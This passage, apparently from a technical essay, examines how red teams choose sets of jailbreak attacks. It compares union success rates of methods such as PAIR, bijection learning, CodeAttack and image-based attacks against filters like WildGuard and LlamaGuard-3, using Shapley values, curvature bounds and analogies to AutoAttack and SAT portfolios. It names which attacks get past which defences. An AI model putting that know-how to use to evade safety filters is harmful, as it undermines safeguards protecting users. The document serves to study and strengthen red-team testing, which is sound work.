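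A union over settings needs careful interpretation because it is also a union over repeated tries. With one round of PAIR on Mistral-7B, the three templates succeeded on 19, 17 and 24 percent of requests. Three independent tries at those rates would together succeed on 49 percent, and the templates together succeeded on 48 percent. At every depth and on both models, the union of the three templates was within six points of what independent tries would give. This could happen if the templates suited different requests, or if success on a given request were partly luck. Running the best template three times would help to separate these explanations, but Maple and colleagues do not report such a test.

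Six of the 36 bijection settings leave all 26 letters unchanged, so they use no cipher and differ only in the number of examples. The union success rate of those six was 95% on Mistral-7B, compared with 100% for all 36 settings. The corresponding rates were 83% and 85% on Qwen3-0.6B, and 31% and 43% on Llama-3.1-8B. Much of the measured gap therefore comes from changing the prompt's length, which is a narrower kind of variety than using different ciphers. All three models are small, and Maple and colleagues did not test closed commercial models because of the cost.

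### Four attacks on image classifiers

Researchers used union success on image classifiers before anyone applied it to jailbreaks. They look for adversarial examples, which are images that a classifier mislabels after changes a person would hardly notice. They measure a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of images the classifier still labels correctly under attack. By 2020 many published defences had turned out to be much weaker than reported, often because their inventors had tested them with a single badly tuned attack.

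*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two follow the classifier's gradients, which show how changes to the image affect its output, but have different objectives. A third looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth tries random changes and uses no gradients. Croce and Hein combined the four because for every classifier at least one works well even when others fail badly, and because attacks of similar strength can succeed on different images.

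Their results support the first reason much more strongly than the second. One classifier kept 89 percent robust accuracy under one of the gradient attacks and zero under the other, so a tester who used only the first would have called a defenceless model robust. But the other three attacks added little to the best one for each classifier. On 41 of the 46 models in the main results, the full suite lowered robust accuracy by less than one point beyond the best single attack, and the largest further drop was 2.2 points. The gap between the best encoded jailbreak and the union was much larger, at 20 to 37 points. A likely reason is that all four image attacks search for a small change within the same fixed limit, so several of them tend to find one when it exists, while jailbreaks can alter a request in many more ways.

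The suite was still a large improvement on earlier practice. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 classifiers that had no random component. For all but one, they found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases the difference was more than 10 points.

AutoAttack remains in wide use. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public benchmark for robust classifiers. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) also uses it, and attributes its popularity partly to the diversity of its attacks. The same paper repeats older advice that testers should also run adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence under test. A fixed suite cannot supply these, and Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. *Evaluating the Evaluators*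 (2025) warns that inconsistencies between tests can distort their results. It presents AttackBench, a framework with a public leaderboard that compares implementations of gradient-based attacks for effectiveness and efficiency.

### A winning pair from tenth and thirteenth place

In the 2021 SAT Competition, for example, the best pair of solvers came from well down the ranking. The organisers looked for the two solvers that would do best as a team if the faster of the two handled each problem. *A Comprehensive Study of k-Portfolios of Recent SAT Solvers* (Bach, Iser and Böhm, 2022) reports that the best pair was CaDiCaL_PriPro, which had finished tenth in the main track, and lstech_maple, which had finished thirteenth.

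CaDiCaL_PriPro received a special innovation prize for its place in this pair. According to ZIB's *Benjamin Kaiser and Robert Clausecker win Special Innovation Price SAT Competition 2021* (2021), it was faster than every other solver on 21 of the 400 problems. It was particularly good at proving that a problem has no solution, meaning that no setting of the variables works. Its overall rank was modest, but it was valuable alongside a partner that was faster on other problems.

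Utility here means speed, so two solvers can complete each other even when both would eventually solve the same problems. Bach and colleagues averaged running times over the problems, counting each unsolved problem as 10,000 seconds, twice the time limit. No solver dominated by this measure. Of the 325 problems that at least one solver finished, the three best solvers overall were the fastest on only 25, 22 and 20. The best pair left out the best single solver in the 2020 competition data as well as in the 2021 data.

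Bach and colleagues also drew 1,000 random teams of five solvers from the 2021 data and measured how each solver's presence correlated with the team's score. All the correlations lay between −0.24 and 0.23, so a particular solver's presence did little to predict how good the team was. We would expect this if a solver's worth depends heavily on its teammates. The pair's score assumes that the better solver is always chosen for each problem, but a red team doesn't have to choose, because it can run both attacks on every request.

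### Why attacks overlap

Two attacks can overlap because they share a mechanism. The set-theory and formal-logic attacks both disguise a request as mathematics. When WildGuard was the filter, the restating step lowered the success rates of both, from 12 percent to 1 percent for set theory and from 14 percent to 4 percent for formal logic.

Attacks with different mechanisms can still overlap if they exploit the same weakness in the target. The six image attacks in the same study present the request in different ways, such as fading the text, partly covering it, or drawing it as a flowchart or a list. Four of the five filters read only text, so they blocked none of these attacks. Once the filters could read a transcription, the success rates of five attacks fell from between 8 and 31 percent to between 1 and 9 percent with WildGuard. The rate for the sixth, which scatters the request across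 the image, fell only from 35 to 31 percent. This attack also exploited a second weakness, because the short restatement of the scattered pieces often lost the point of the request.

Overlap therefore depends on the target and its defence as well as on the attacks. The paraphrasing defence cut CodeAttack's success rate from 59 percent to 2 percent, because a paraphrase of a program no longer runs, but raised the scattered-image attack's from 34 percent to 51 percent. Against the restating step with WildGuard, CodeAttack succeeded 46 percent of the time and the scattered-image attack 31 percent, so CodeAttack is far more useful against this defence than against paraphrasing.

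Changing the model can matter just as much. The bijection learning setting that worked best on Mistral-7B had a success rate of 81 percent there and 1 percent on Llama-3.1-8B. Of Croce and Hein's four image attacks, the random search was the weakest on most classifiers of small colour photographs but the strongest, or tied for strongest, on all nine classifiers of handwritten digits.

A measured overlap can quickly go out of date when a defense changes. With the LlamaGuard-3 filter alone, CodeAttack broke 2 percent of requests, all of which other attacks also broke, so a team could have dropped it without reducing the number of requests broken. After developers added the restating step, CodeAttack broke 49 percent, more than any other attack, and was the only attack to break 18 of the 100 requests.

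## Why no individual score can identify the best set

For any one budget, there is a list of scores that identifies the best set. If the best five attacks are already known, for example, each can be given a score of 1 and every other attack a score of 0. The hard part is computing such a list without finding the set first. Each of the fixed scoring rules described so far, such as averaging an attack's gains over all joining orders, picks the wrong set for some collections of attacks.

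### One list of scores, many utilities

A utility assigns a number to every set of attacks. If there are $n$ attacks and the empty set has value zero, the utility has $2^n-1$ other values, each of which could in principle be anything, while a list of scores has only $n$. The utility has 15 such values for four attacks and more than a billion for 30. A rule that reduces the utility to $n$ scores by adding and averaging must therefore give the same scores for many different utilities.

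We can say exactly what information the Shapley value loses. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* that the scores are linear in the utility and that the lost part has dimension $2^n-n-1$, which means there are that many independent ways to change the utility without changing any attack's score.

Wang and colleagues use a convenient set of these changes in a proof. Take any group $T$ of two or more attacks, and let $u_T(S)$ be 1 if the set $S$ contains exactly one member of $T$, and 0 otherwise. In any joining order, the first member of $T$ to arrive raises $u_T$ by 1, the second lowers it by 1, and the rest change nothing. Each member is as likely to arrive first as second, so its average gain is zero. There is one such pattern for each group of two or more attacks, which makes $2^n-n-1$ patterns, and every utility has the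 form

$$v(S) = \sum_{a\in S}\phi_a + \sum_{|T|\ge 2}\alpha_T\,u_T(S),$$

where the $\alpha_T$ are fixed numbers. The first sum is an additive utility with the Shapley values as its weights. Ranking by Shapley value finds the set with the largest first sum and ignores the second.

In the running example, A and B both break requests 1 to 8, C breaks 9 to 11 and D breaks 12. The second sum therefore has a single term, which adds 4 requests to any set that contains exactly one of A and B. A and C together break 4 + 3 + 4 = 11 requests, while A and B together break only 4 + 4 = 8.

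Now suppose that on another model A breaks requests 1 to 4, B breaks 5 to 8, and C and D break the same requests as before. No attacks overlap, the Shapley values are again 4, 4, 3 and 1, and the best pair is A and B. Ranking by Shapley value picks A and B for both models, but that pair is not the best one for the original model.

### Comparing two sets by their scores

Wang and colleagues generalize this to comparing two sets. A tester knows the Shapley value of every attack but has not measured the utility of either set, and must say which set is better. The tester may use any rule, including one that involves chance. They show in Theorem 3 that for any list of Shapley values and any two different sets, neither empty nor the full collection, some utility with those values makes the first set at least as good as the second, and another makes it worse. The theorem requires at least three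 attacks. With only two, the attack with the higher Shapley value is always better on its own.

Theorem 2 has a short proof. Suppose that after seeing the scores, the tester declares $S_2$ better than $S_1$ with probability $p$. The tester is then right with probability $1-p$ if the true utility favours $S_1$, and with probability $p$ if it favours $S_2$. The scores are the same in both cases, so $p$ is the same and the two probabilities add up to 1. For each case, Wang and colleagues take a rule's lowest chance of being right over all possible utilities, and prove that these two numbers add up to at most 1. A tester can reach that limit by ignoring the scores and tossing a coin.

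The original example has three organisations that each hold some training data, but the same numbers apply to three attacks, P, Q and R, and three kinds of failure. Suppose a third of the test requests ask for help with weapons, a third with malware and a third with fraud. On Model X, P succeeds on the weapons requests, Q on malware and R on fraud. On Model Y, P and Q each succeed on both weapons and malware, and R succeeds on fraud.

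| Attacks used | Union success on Model X | Union success on Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Q | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| R | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| P and Q | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| P and R | 2/3 | 1 |
| Q and R | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

On Model X, each attack adds 1/3 whenever it joins, so its Shapley value is 1/3. On Model Y, R also adds 1/3 whenever it joins. P adds 2/3 in the three of six joining orders where it comes before Q and nothing in the other three, so its average is also 1/3, as is Q's. The Shapley values are the same on both models, but all three pairs are equally good on Model X, while P and Q are the worst pair on Model Y.

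R belongs to a best pair on both models, but always including it would not be safe on every model. P and R could be the two attacks that overlap on another model, and Q and R could overlap on yet another. The Shapley values would still be 1/3 each on those models. Whichever pair the tester chooses is the worst pair on one of the models discussed here.

Wang and colleagues extend Theorem 3 to a family of semivalues that includes the leave-one-out value and the Banzhaf value. They do not mention the exception for leave-one-out, which correctly orders the sets that lack exactly one attack, so dropping the attack with the lowest leave-one-out value leaves the best set of $n-1$. Singleton gains identify the best single attack, but neither fact helps with budgets between 1 and $n-1$.

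Combining several scores does not help in general either. On Models X and Y, a tester who also knew the success rates could tell the models apart, since P succeeds on a third of requests on one and two thirds on the other. But suppose four attacks, J, K, L and M, each break six of 12 requests, with J and K breaking the same six and L and M breaking the other six. Every attack has a success rate of 50 percent, a leave-one-out value of zero, and Shapley and Banzhaf values of 3 requests. These scores stay the same if the matching pairs are instead J with L and K with M, or J with M and K with L. Each pair breaks only six requests in one of these three arrangements and all 12 in the other two. No semivalue can tell the arrangements apart, because they differ only in which attack has which name. A table of pairwise overlaps would show which arrangement is present.

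### Scores that look at one attack at a time

The idea that the best individuals may make a poor team predates all of this work. In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published a much-discussed model of group problem-solving. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* describes the model's possible solutions as points on a circle, each with a random value. Each team member searches by checking certain positions clockwise from the best solution found so far, and the next member starts where the last one stopped. Diverse teams of middling searchers could do better than teams of the best individual searchers, who tended to search in similar ways.

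This result is about a particular class of search problems and does not always carry over to people. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* describes a study by Krause and colleagues in which the prediction held when people estimated the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same people worked on an abstract statistical problem.

Hong and Page's example shows that ranking people by how well they do alone can fail. Kleinberg and Raghu (2015), in *Team Performance with Test Scores*, asked whether a better test could succeed. They consider tests that give each candidate a score that doesn't depend on who else has applied. They call a test good enough if, for every pool of candidates and every $k$, the $k$ top scorers are within a constant factor of the best team, for example at least a tenth as good.

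Their Theorem 3.6 shows that no individual score can identify the best set for union-type utilities. In their model, each candidate has a set of perspectives, and a team's value is the number of different perspectives among its members. Union success has the same form, with attacks as the candidates and the requests they break as the perspectives. The theorem holds even if an attack's score uses everything about that attack, including exactly which requests it breaks, as long as it uses nothing about the other attacks in the collection.

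The proof uses several groups of nearly identical attacks. For a budget of five attacks, each group has six attacks and its own six requests. Each attack breaks five of its group's requests and misses a different one. Five attacks from the same group break only six requests in total, but five attacks from five different groups break 25.

Suppose the test scores the attacks in any way at all. Some group has a lowest score at least as high as the lowest score in every other group, so each of its attacks scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring attack in any other group. Suppose the team's collection consists of five attacks from this group and the lowest-scoring attack from each of five other groups. If ties go against the team, the top five all come from the first group, and they break 6 requests out of a possible 25. For a budget of $k$, ranking breaks $k+1$ requests out of a possible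 $k^2$. With ten attacks, that is 11 out of 100, and the ratio of possible to broken requests keeps growing with the budget. Kleinberg and Raghu's own argument is a little longer.

Kleinberg and Raghu prove the same for another utility with diminishing returns. Each candidate is a direction in space, and a team's value is the number of independent directions it covers. They also found that a well-chosen test works when candidates' results are independent of each other and the utility counts only the best results.

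When candidates complement each other, choosing by individual score can lose all the available value. Their Theorem 3.9 uses a utility that counts the pairs of team members who work well together. Suppose that all members of a group work well with each other and with nobody outside it. Five people from one group then make ten good pairs, and five people from five different groups make none. Now suppose the candidates are five members of the group whose highest score is the lowest, plus the top scorer from each of five other groups. Those five outsiders score at least as high as anyone in the group, so choosing by score selects them and produces a team worth zero. If some attacks are useful for a defence only when developers combine them with others, ranking attacks one by one could fail in the same way.

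Theorem 3.6 does not apply to Shapley values because they depend on the whole collection. In the collection of ten attacks used in the proof, ranking by Shapley value identifies the best set. Each of the five attacks from separate groups has a Shapley value of 5 requests, while each attack from the chosen group has a value of 1.2, because the attacks in that group break almost all the same requests.

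But they fail just as badly on a different collection. Suppose five attacks all break the same ten requests. There are also four groups of six attacks, and every attack in a group breaks the same ten requests, which no other group breaks. An attack in the group of five has a Shapley value of 10/5 = 2, and an attack in a group of six has 10/6, or about 1.67. The top five are therefore the five identical attacks, which break 10 requests, while one attack from each of the five groups would break 50. Banzhaf values lead to the same choice. The construction works for any budget $k$, and the best set then breaks $k$ times as many requests as the top $k$ attacks.

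### The best two measurements

Engineers ran into this problem in the 1970s while working on pattern recognition, where a program sorts items into classes using a few measurements. Each extra measurement takes resources, so they wanted the $k$ measurements that would give the fewest errors. Toussaint (1971), in *Note on optimal selection of independent binary-valued features for pattern recognition*, gave an example in which the best set leaves out the best single measurement. Thomas Cover went further in *The Best Two Independent Measurements Are Not the Two Best* (1974), showing that two runs of the measurement that is worse on its own can give fewer errors than any other pair.

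For example, in a batch where half the items are faulty, Test 1 misjudges 20 percent of the faulty items and 20 percent of the sound ones. Test 2 never flags a sound item but misses half of the faulty ones, so it is wrong on 25 percent of all items, and Test 1 is the better single test.

Suppose an inspector can run two tests on each item, or one test twice, and that the errors are independent once we know whether the item is faulty. Running Test 1 twice leaves the error rate at 20 percent, because the inspector can only guess when the results disagree. Running each test once and treating any alarm as a fault lowers the rate to 15 percent. Running Test 2 twice lowers it to 12.5 percent, because only a quarter of the faults escape both runs. The best pair therefore excludes Test 1, which is the better test on its own, even though the errors are independent.

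Under union success, the best set can also leave out the best single attack. Suppose there are 12 requests and four attacks. Attack A breaks requests 3 to 9, B breaks 4 to 10, C breaks 1 to 6, and D breaks 7 to 12. A and B are the strongest individually, with seven requests each, but together they break only eight, fewer than any other pair. C and D break six each and all 12 together. A ranking that gives the best choice for a budget of one must start with A or B, but the best pair is C and D. So no ranking gives the best choice for both budgets, even if whoever makes it knows the utility of every set.

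Cover and Van Campenhout (1977), in *On the Possible Orderings in the Measurement Selection Problem*, proved that sets of measurements can rank by error rate in any order, with one constraint: adding a measurement to a set cannot make the best possible classifier worse. This holds even when the measurements are normally distributed. For example, the three measurements that are weakest individually could form the best set of three. Cover and Van Campenhout concluded that no known step-by-step procedure that skips some of the sets is sure to find the best one.

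Hamilton's *Correlated Variables Are Not Always Redundant* gives an extreme case from regression, in which two variables that each have almost no correlation with an outcome together predict it perfectly. This can happen when the outcome is the small difference between two large quantities. Neither quantity alone is much help in predicting the difference, but subtracting one from the other gives it exactly.

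In *On the Complexity of Discrete Feature Selection for Optimal Classification*, Peña and Nilsson prove the result about orderings for measurements with any finite number of possible values. They add that a method can do arbitrarily badly if it skips even one set of size $k$, because that set may have a far lower error rate than all the others. Ruling out exact copies and ties does not change this.

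The same two assumptions do make it easy to find the smallest set that is as good as the full collection. Peña and Nilsson show that this set consists of every measurement whose removal from the full collection would raise the error rate. This method, selection by leave-one-out value, fails for union success in the running example, where it would discard both A and B.

Cover and Van Campenhout's result is about error rates, but a similar one holds for union success. For any strict order of all the sets in which adding an attack always moves a set up, there is a test list on which union success ranks the sets in that order. For each set, the list includes some requests that every attack outside the set breaks and no attack inside it does. The lowest set has the most requests, and the number halves at each step up the order, down to one for the highest. Of any two sets, the lower one misses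 at least its own requests, which outnumber those of all the sets above it combined. The higher one misses only its own requests and those of the larger sets that contain it. These sets all rank above the lower one, so the higher set breaks more requests.

This recipe needs 65,535 requests for four attacks, and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for ten. It therefore can't produce every order from a list of 100 requests. But the examples with 12 requests show that ranking attacks can fail to identify the best set even when the list is short.

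### Real utilities are not arbitrary

A fair objection is that these results allow utilities that no red team would meet. Theorem 2 concerns the worst case over every utility, and its proof may need utilities in which adding an attack makes a set much worse. It also covers comparisons between a set and its subsets, where the subset can never have higher union success. Scores carry some information about union success. For example, an attack with a Shapley value of zero breaks no requests, so a tester can safely leave it out.

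Tian and colleagues make this objection about training data. A model's accuracy comes from particular data and a particular training method, so the negative result about arbitrary utilities need not apply to it. They point out that selecting data by Shapley value has worked well on some machine learning tasks, which suggests that the utilities in those tasks have some helpful structure.

Even so, they found that validation accuracy, the usual utility, lacks the structure that ranking needs. In their measurements, sets with the same total Shapley value differed in accuracy. They attribute this to accuracy being an average over many kinds of example. Two training items that help with different classes can have equal Shapley values. Once the model handles one item's class well, the other item is worth more, but the scores do not change. Ranking can therefore fill the training set with near-duplicates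 or with items from a single class.

Tian and colleagues found that, for a single validation example, total Shapley value predicted well whether the model would classify it correctly. They prove that this holds if each training item consistently either helps or harms on that example, and they found few exceptions in practice. Union success is similar. If there were only one request, any attack that breaks it would be a perfect choice, and ranking would find one, so overlap between attacks does harm only when there is more than one request.

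Impossibility theorems cannot establish how often this happens in practice. Real collections can contain near-duplicates, such as the SAT solvers Riss and Riss.1. But on most of the image classifiers Croce and Hein tested, one attack alone succeeded on almost all the inputs that any of the attacks broke, so a ranking that put it first could have lost very little.

The theorems show that a good score alone cannot justify a team's ranking. The team also needs some reason to believe that ranking works for its utility, for example that its strongest attacks mostly break different requests.

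## How much ranking loses, and when it loses nothing

Ranking loses nothing when utility is additive, because every semivalue of an attack then equals that attack's fixed weight. Chi and colleagues prove that ranking by Shapley, Banzhaf or similar values is then optimal at every budget. Ranking can also lose nothing under conditions weaker than additivity.

Wang and colleagues prove that ranking by Shapley value also finds the best set for every budget when the utility is an increasing function $f$ of an additive one:

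$$v(S) = f\Bigl(w_0 + \sum_{a\in S} w_a\Bigr).$$

The function may have diminishing returns as the set grows, but it never gives a larger total a lower value. If attack $a$ has a larger weight than attack $b$, replacing $b$ with $a$ cannot make any set worse, so $a$'s Shapley value is at least as high as $b$'s.

Attacks fit this form if luck alone decides which requests they break. Suppose attack $a$ breaks any request with probability $p_a$, whatever the request and whatever the other attacks do. The expected union success rate is then

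$$1-\prod_{a\in S}(1-p_a) = 1-\exp\Bigl(-\sum_{a\in S} w_a\Bigr), \qquad w_a = -\ln(1-p_a).$$

If three attacks succeed independently on 50, 40 and 30 percent of requests, together they break 79 percent, which is less than the 120 percent their rates add up to. The best pair is still the top two, which break 70 percent. Ranking can choose a worse set when some attacks overlap more than others, but not because of diminishing returns alone.

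Real requests differ, and an attack that works on one may fail on another, so union success over a list of requests generally does not have this form.

### When every good attack beats every bad one

Wang and colleagues' Theorem 4 covers collections that divide into good and bad items. Suppose there are exactly $k$ good items, and replacing a bad item with a good one never lowers a set's utility. The good items then form the best set of size $k$, because any other set of that size can be turned into it through such replacements. They also have the highest Shapley values, because a good item always contributes at least as much utility as a bad one would in its place.

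Ranking attacks by success rate loses nothing when the budget only requires dropping attacks that never work. Six of the 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues ran on GPT-5.1 succeeded on no requests, so a team with a budget of 24 could drop those six. Ranking by leave-one-out value would not be safe even here, because a strong attack with a duplicate also scores zero.

The theorem applies only when the budget equals the number of good items, and it doesn't help choose among them. Its condition is also hard to meet. In the running example, A alone breaks more requests than C alone, but once B is in the set, A breaks no additional requests and C breaks three more.

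Training data with wrong labels comes closer to meeting the condition. Wang and colleagues took several datasets, flipped the labels of a chosen share of the items, and trained classifiers on the items with the highest Shapley values. They compared each selection with 50,000 random sets of the same size. On clean data, the Shapley selection was sometimes slightly better than the average random set and sometimes worse, and it did much worse than the best random set. When many labels were wrong, it matched or beat the best random set. By analogy, a ranking should be good at removing broken attacks and much less reliable at choosing among attacks that all work.

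Wang and colleagues also propose a way to check whether a ranking is likely to work. A developer fits a function of the transformed-additive form to sets whose utility is already measured, then measures how much variation the fit leaves unexplained. Across 200 noisy versions of each dataset, a small unexplained share was associated with good selection by Shapley value. A large share was a weak guide to how well selection would work, because the form is sufficient for ranking to work but not necessary. The check was also less reliable for comparing datasets from different fields. A team could apply it to defence utility with little extra work, since estimating Shapley values already requires measuring many sets.

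### Curvature and the worst case

Outside the safe cases, the possible loss depends on how steeply returns diminish. Assume that the utility is submodular, that adding an attack never lowers it, that the empty set is worth zero, and that every attack is worth something alone. Its curvature is

$$c = 1-\min_{a\in N}\frac{v(N)-v(N\setminus\{a\})}{v(\{a\})}.$$

The fraction compares an attack's leave-one-out value with its singleton gain. If the two are equal for every attack, the utility is additive and $c=0$. If some attack adds nothing once all the others are present, $c=1$. For union success, the fraction is the share of an attack's broken requests that no other attack breaks. In the running example, this share is 0 out of 8 for A, so $c=1$. A single duplicated attack makes $c=1$ in a collection of any size.

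We can derive a guarantee for ranking by singleton gain from curvature. Let $T$ be the $k$ attacks with the largest singleton gains, $\Sigma$ the sum of those gains, and $g$ the largest of them.

1. Under diminishing returns, no set is worth more than the sum of its members' singleton gains. No $k$ attacks have a larger sum than $T$, so the best set is worth at most $\Sigma$.
2. Build $T$ one attack at a time, beginning with the strongest. That attack contributes $g$, and each later one contributes at least $1-c$ times its singleton gain. Therefore $v(T)\ge g+(1-c)(\Sigma-g)=(1-c)\Sigma+cg$.
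3. The largest of $k$ gains is at least their average, so $g\ge\Sigma/k$.

Together these steps give

$$v(T)\ \ge\ \Bigl(1-c+\frac{c}{k}\Bigr)\,v(S_k^\star).$$

*Curvature and Optimal Algorithms for Learning and Minimizing Submodular Functions* (2013) shows that the sum of singleton gains is at most the set's value divided by the same factor. It also proves that no additive upper bound on the utility can guarantee a smaller overstatement.

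With $c=0.5$ and $k=4$, ranking is guaranteed to reach at least $1-0.5+0.125=0.625$ of the optimum. An example with eight attacks shows that it can do no better than this. Each attack breaks ten requests. Four of them all break the same five requests, plus five that no other attack breaks. The other four don't overlap with any attack. All eight have the same success rate, so ranking may pick the four that overlap. Those four break $5+4\times5=25$ requests, which is 0.625 of the 40 that the other four break.

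At $c=1$ the guarantee falls to $1/k$. Kleinberg and Raghu describe a case in which ranking does no better than that, where a team's value is the expected score of its best member. Some candidates always score slightly more than 1. Others score $n$ with probability $1/n$ and otherwise 0, so their average is 1. Ranking by average picks the reliable candidates, and the team's best score stays just above 1 regardless of its size. With $n=100$, a team of five risky candidates has an expected best score of 4.90. A second success would add nothing, but two of them seldom succeed together. As $n$ grows, the expected best score approaches 5.

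Curvature is a crude measure of how much ranking loses, because a single attack can determine it. It can also be high when ranking loses nothing. If each of 30 attacks independently had a 20 percent chance of breaking any request, the curvature would be above 0.99, but ranking would still choose the best set.

A team that has recorded its results can often use them to find a much better guarantee. In Zhang and colleagues' test of eleven attacks on an undefended model, some attacks added nothing to the rest, so the curvature was 1 and the general guarantee for five attacks is only 20 percent of the optimum. But every top-$k$ set by success rate contains the best single attack, and no set can break more than all eleven. Dividing what the best attack breaks by what all eleven break together therefore gives a guaranteed fraction of the optimum at any budget. That fraction was 66 percent in this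 test and at least 53 percent with safety filters in place.

### The guarantee for Shapley values

Chi and colleagues prove a bound for Shapley values and the other semivalues, including leave-one-out. If $T$ is now the top $k$ attacks by any of these scores, then

$$v(T)\ \ge\ (1-c)^2\,v(S_k^\star).$$

One factor of $1-c$ comes from the scores. Every marginal gain of an attack lies between $1-c$ times its singleton gain and the full singleton gain, so any average of those gains does too. Ranking by such an average can therefore place an attack above one with a larger singleton gain, but only if its own singleton gain is at least $1-c$ times as large. The other factor comes from overlap among the chosen attacks, as before.

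| Curvature | Guarantee for singleton gain, $k=4$ | Guarantee for semivalues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

For comparison, *Optimal approximation for submodular and supermodular optimization with bounded curvature* (2013) quotes a formula that gives a classic guarantee of about 0.79 for choosing attacks jointly when the curvature is 0.5.

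Ranking by semivalue can give better results than ranking by singleton gain, despite its weaker guarantee. Part of the gap between the guarantees comes from the proof, since applying the singleton proof's sharper treatment of overlap raises the semivalue bound to $(1-c)(1-c+c/k)$, or from 0.25 to 0.31 in the example. On the eight attacks where ranking by singleton gain falls to 0.625, ranking by Shapley value picks the best set, because each overlapping attack has a Shapley value of $5+5/4=6.25$ requests and each separate attack has a value of 10.

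Ranking by Shapley value can also do far worse than ranking by success rate. Suppose ten attacks are copies that all break the same 20 requests, while X and Y each break three requests that no other attack breaks. Each copy has a Shapley value of 2, and X and Y have 3 each. The top two by Shapley value are therefore X and Y, which together break 6 requests. The top two by success rate are two of the copies, which break 20. The best pair is one copy plus either X or Y, which breaks 23. With more copies that break more requests, the Shapley choice can break an arbitrarily small fraction of what the best pair breaks. A collection with many variants of one successful jailbreak could have this problem.

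Chi and colleagues describe their bound as a worst-case result, more useful for explaining failures than for predicting success. None of the bounds in the table applies to defence utility when attacks complement each other or interfere, because the derivations assume diminishing returns and a utility that never falls.

### The expected best of k tries

Kleinberg and Raghu's risky candidates fare badly in a ranking by average, but a different individual score would put them first. Instead of asking how well a candidate does on average, Kleinberg and Raghu ask how good the best result would be if the candidate tried $k$ times independently:

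$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(X^{(1)},\dots,X^{(k)})\bigr],$$

where each $X^{(i)}$ is an independent copy of the candidate's random result. They regard this as a measure of potential.

For a red team, the result could be a judge's grade for how harmful an answer is, from 0 to 10. Suppose one kind of attack always gets a 3, and another gets a 10 one time in five and a 0 otherwise. Their average grades are 3 and 2, but their expected best grades over five tries are 3 and 6.7. For a budget of five, the new score therefore ranks the riskier kind higher. This is correct if the attacks' results are independent, because five different risky attacks then also have an expected best grade of 6.7.

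Kleinberg and Raghu prove that the value of the top $k$ candidates by this score is always within a factor of just under 30 of the best team's value, provided that the candidates' results are independent and a team's value is its expected best result. This guarantee is weak, and for budgets below 30 it is lower than the $1/k$ that ranking by average already has, but it does not shrink as the budget grows. The result extends to teams valued by the sum of their best $h$ results, with the score using $k/h$ tries instead of $k$. When every member's result counts, $h = k$, so the score uses one try and becomes the plain average, and ranking by it finds the best team.

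When a judge records only success or failure, ranking attacks by the score gives the same order as ranking them by success rate, because an attack with success rate $p$ scores $1-(1-p)^k$, which rises with $p$. If the attacks are independent in the way the theorem requires, that order is the best one, by the earlier formula.

Attacks that exploit the same weakness are not independent, because they succeed and fail together. In the running example, A and B each break a randomly drawn request with probability two thirds. If they were independent, they would be expected to break 10.7 of the 12 requests between them, but they break 8. For A and C, the expected number under independence is 9 and the actual number is 11. The results are linked because each attack's success depends on which request is drawn. Repeating one attack many times cannot reveal this link, since the repetitions involve no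 other attack.

Kleinberg and Raghu show how much depends on this assumption. Once results can be linked, the problem includes set cover, which asks whether $k$ sets from a given list can cover every item. No known method solves all large cases of set cover quickly. The version they use is union success with each candidate succeeding on a fixed list of items. Their impossibility theorem shows that no individual score works well for it.

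### Replication scores

*A Test Score Based Approach to Stochastic Submodular Optimization* (Sekar, Vojnovic and Yun, 2016) extends the idea to more kinds of utility. A candidate's replication score is the expected value of an imaginary team of $k$ independent copies of that candidate. If a team's value is its best result, the score is the expected best of $k$ tries. The same definition works when a team's value is the sum of its best few results, a capped total, or the chance that at least one member succeeds.

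The top $k$ by replication score are provably worth at least $(1-1/e)/(5-1/e)$ of the optimum, or about 0.136. This bound is better than $1/k$ when the budget $k$ is eight or more. Besides independence, the theorem assumes a form of diminishing returns in which a new member adds less to a team that is already doing well than to one that is doing worse.

The proof shows how a score that ignores the other candidates can still give a guarantee. Any $k$ candidates are worth at least 0.63 times the lowest replication score among them and at most 4 times the highest. If $m$ is the lowest score in the chosen team, that team is worth at least $0.63m$. Everyone left out scores at most $m$, so the members of the best team who were left out are together worth at most $4m$. The best team is therefore worth at most the chosen team plus $4m$, or about 7.3 times the chosen team. Sekar and colleagues also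 show that if some score for individual candidates can bound the utility from below and above in this way, to within a constant factor, then replication scores can too.

Ranking by average is much less dependable. Sekar and colleagues measure this with a family of utilities that runs from the sum of all results to the single best result:

$$\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S} X_i^{\,r}\Bigr)^{1/r}.$$

At $r=1$ this is the sum, and as $r$ grows it approaches the maximum. Ranking by average guarantees a fraction $1/k^{1-1/r}$ of the optimum, where $k$ is the team size. This fraction is 1 for the sum, one fifth for $r=2$ and a team of 25, and approaches $1/k$ as $r$ grows. Scoring each candidate by a fixed percentile of its results also fails to give a constant guarantee when $r$ is small compared with the logarithm of the team size.

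Replication scores have the practical advantage that, unlike Shapley values, they do not change when new candidates arrive. But they depend on the budget, so a team that can run ten attacks instead of five may have to score the collection again.

### Losses measured on training data

Chi and colleagues used dynamic programming, which works backwards through all possible subsets, to find the order of adding training items that gives the highest accuracy averaged over all budgets. On eight datasets, they compared this order with those produced by nine other methods, including Shapley values, leave-one-out and random choice. The best of the nine fell short of the optimal order by 8.39 to 23.76 percent, depending on the dataset.

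These gaps understate what ranking can lose. The optimal order is also a ranking, because each set in it must contain the previous one, so the best set at each budget could be better still. Each gap is also for the best of the nine methods on that dataset. Shapley values did best on three datasets, a variant called Beta Shapley on two, and random choice on one, called fried. But the accuracies varied a good deal between runs, and on one dataset of handwritten digits the optimal order averaged only 0.177, with a standard deviation of 0.213.

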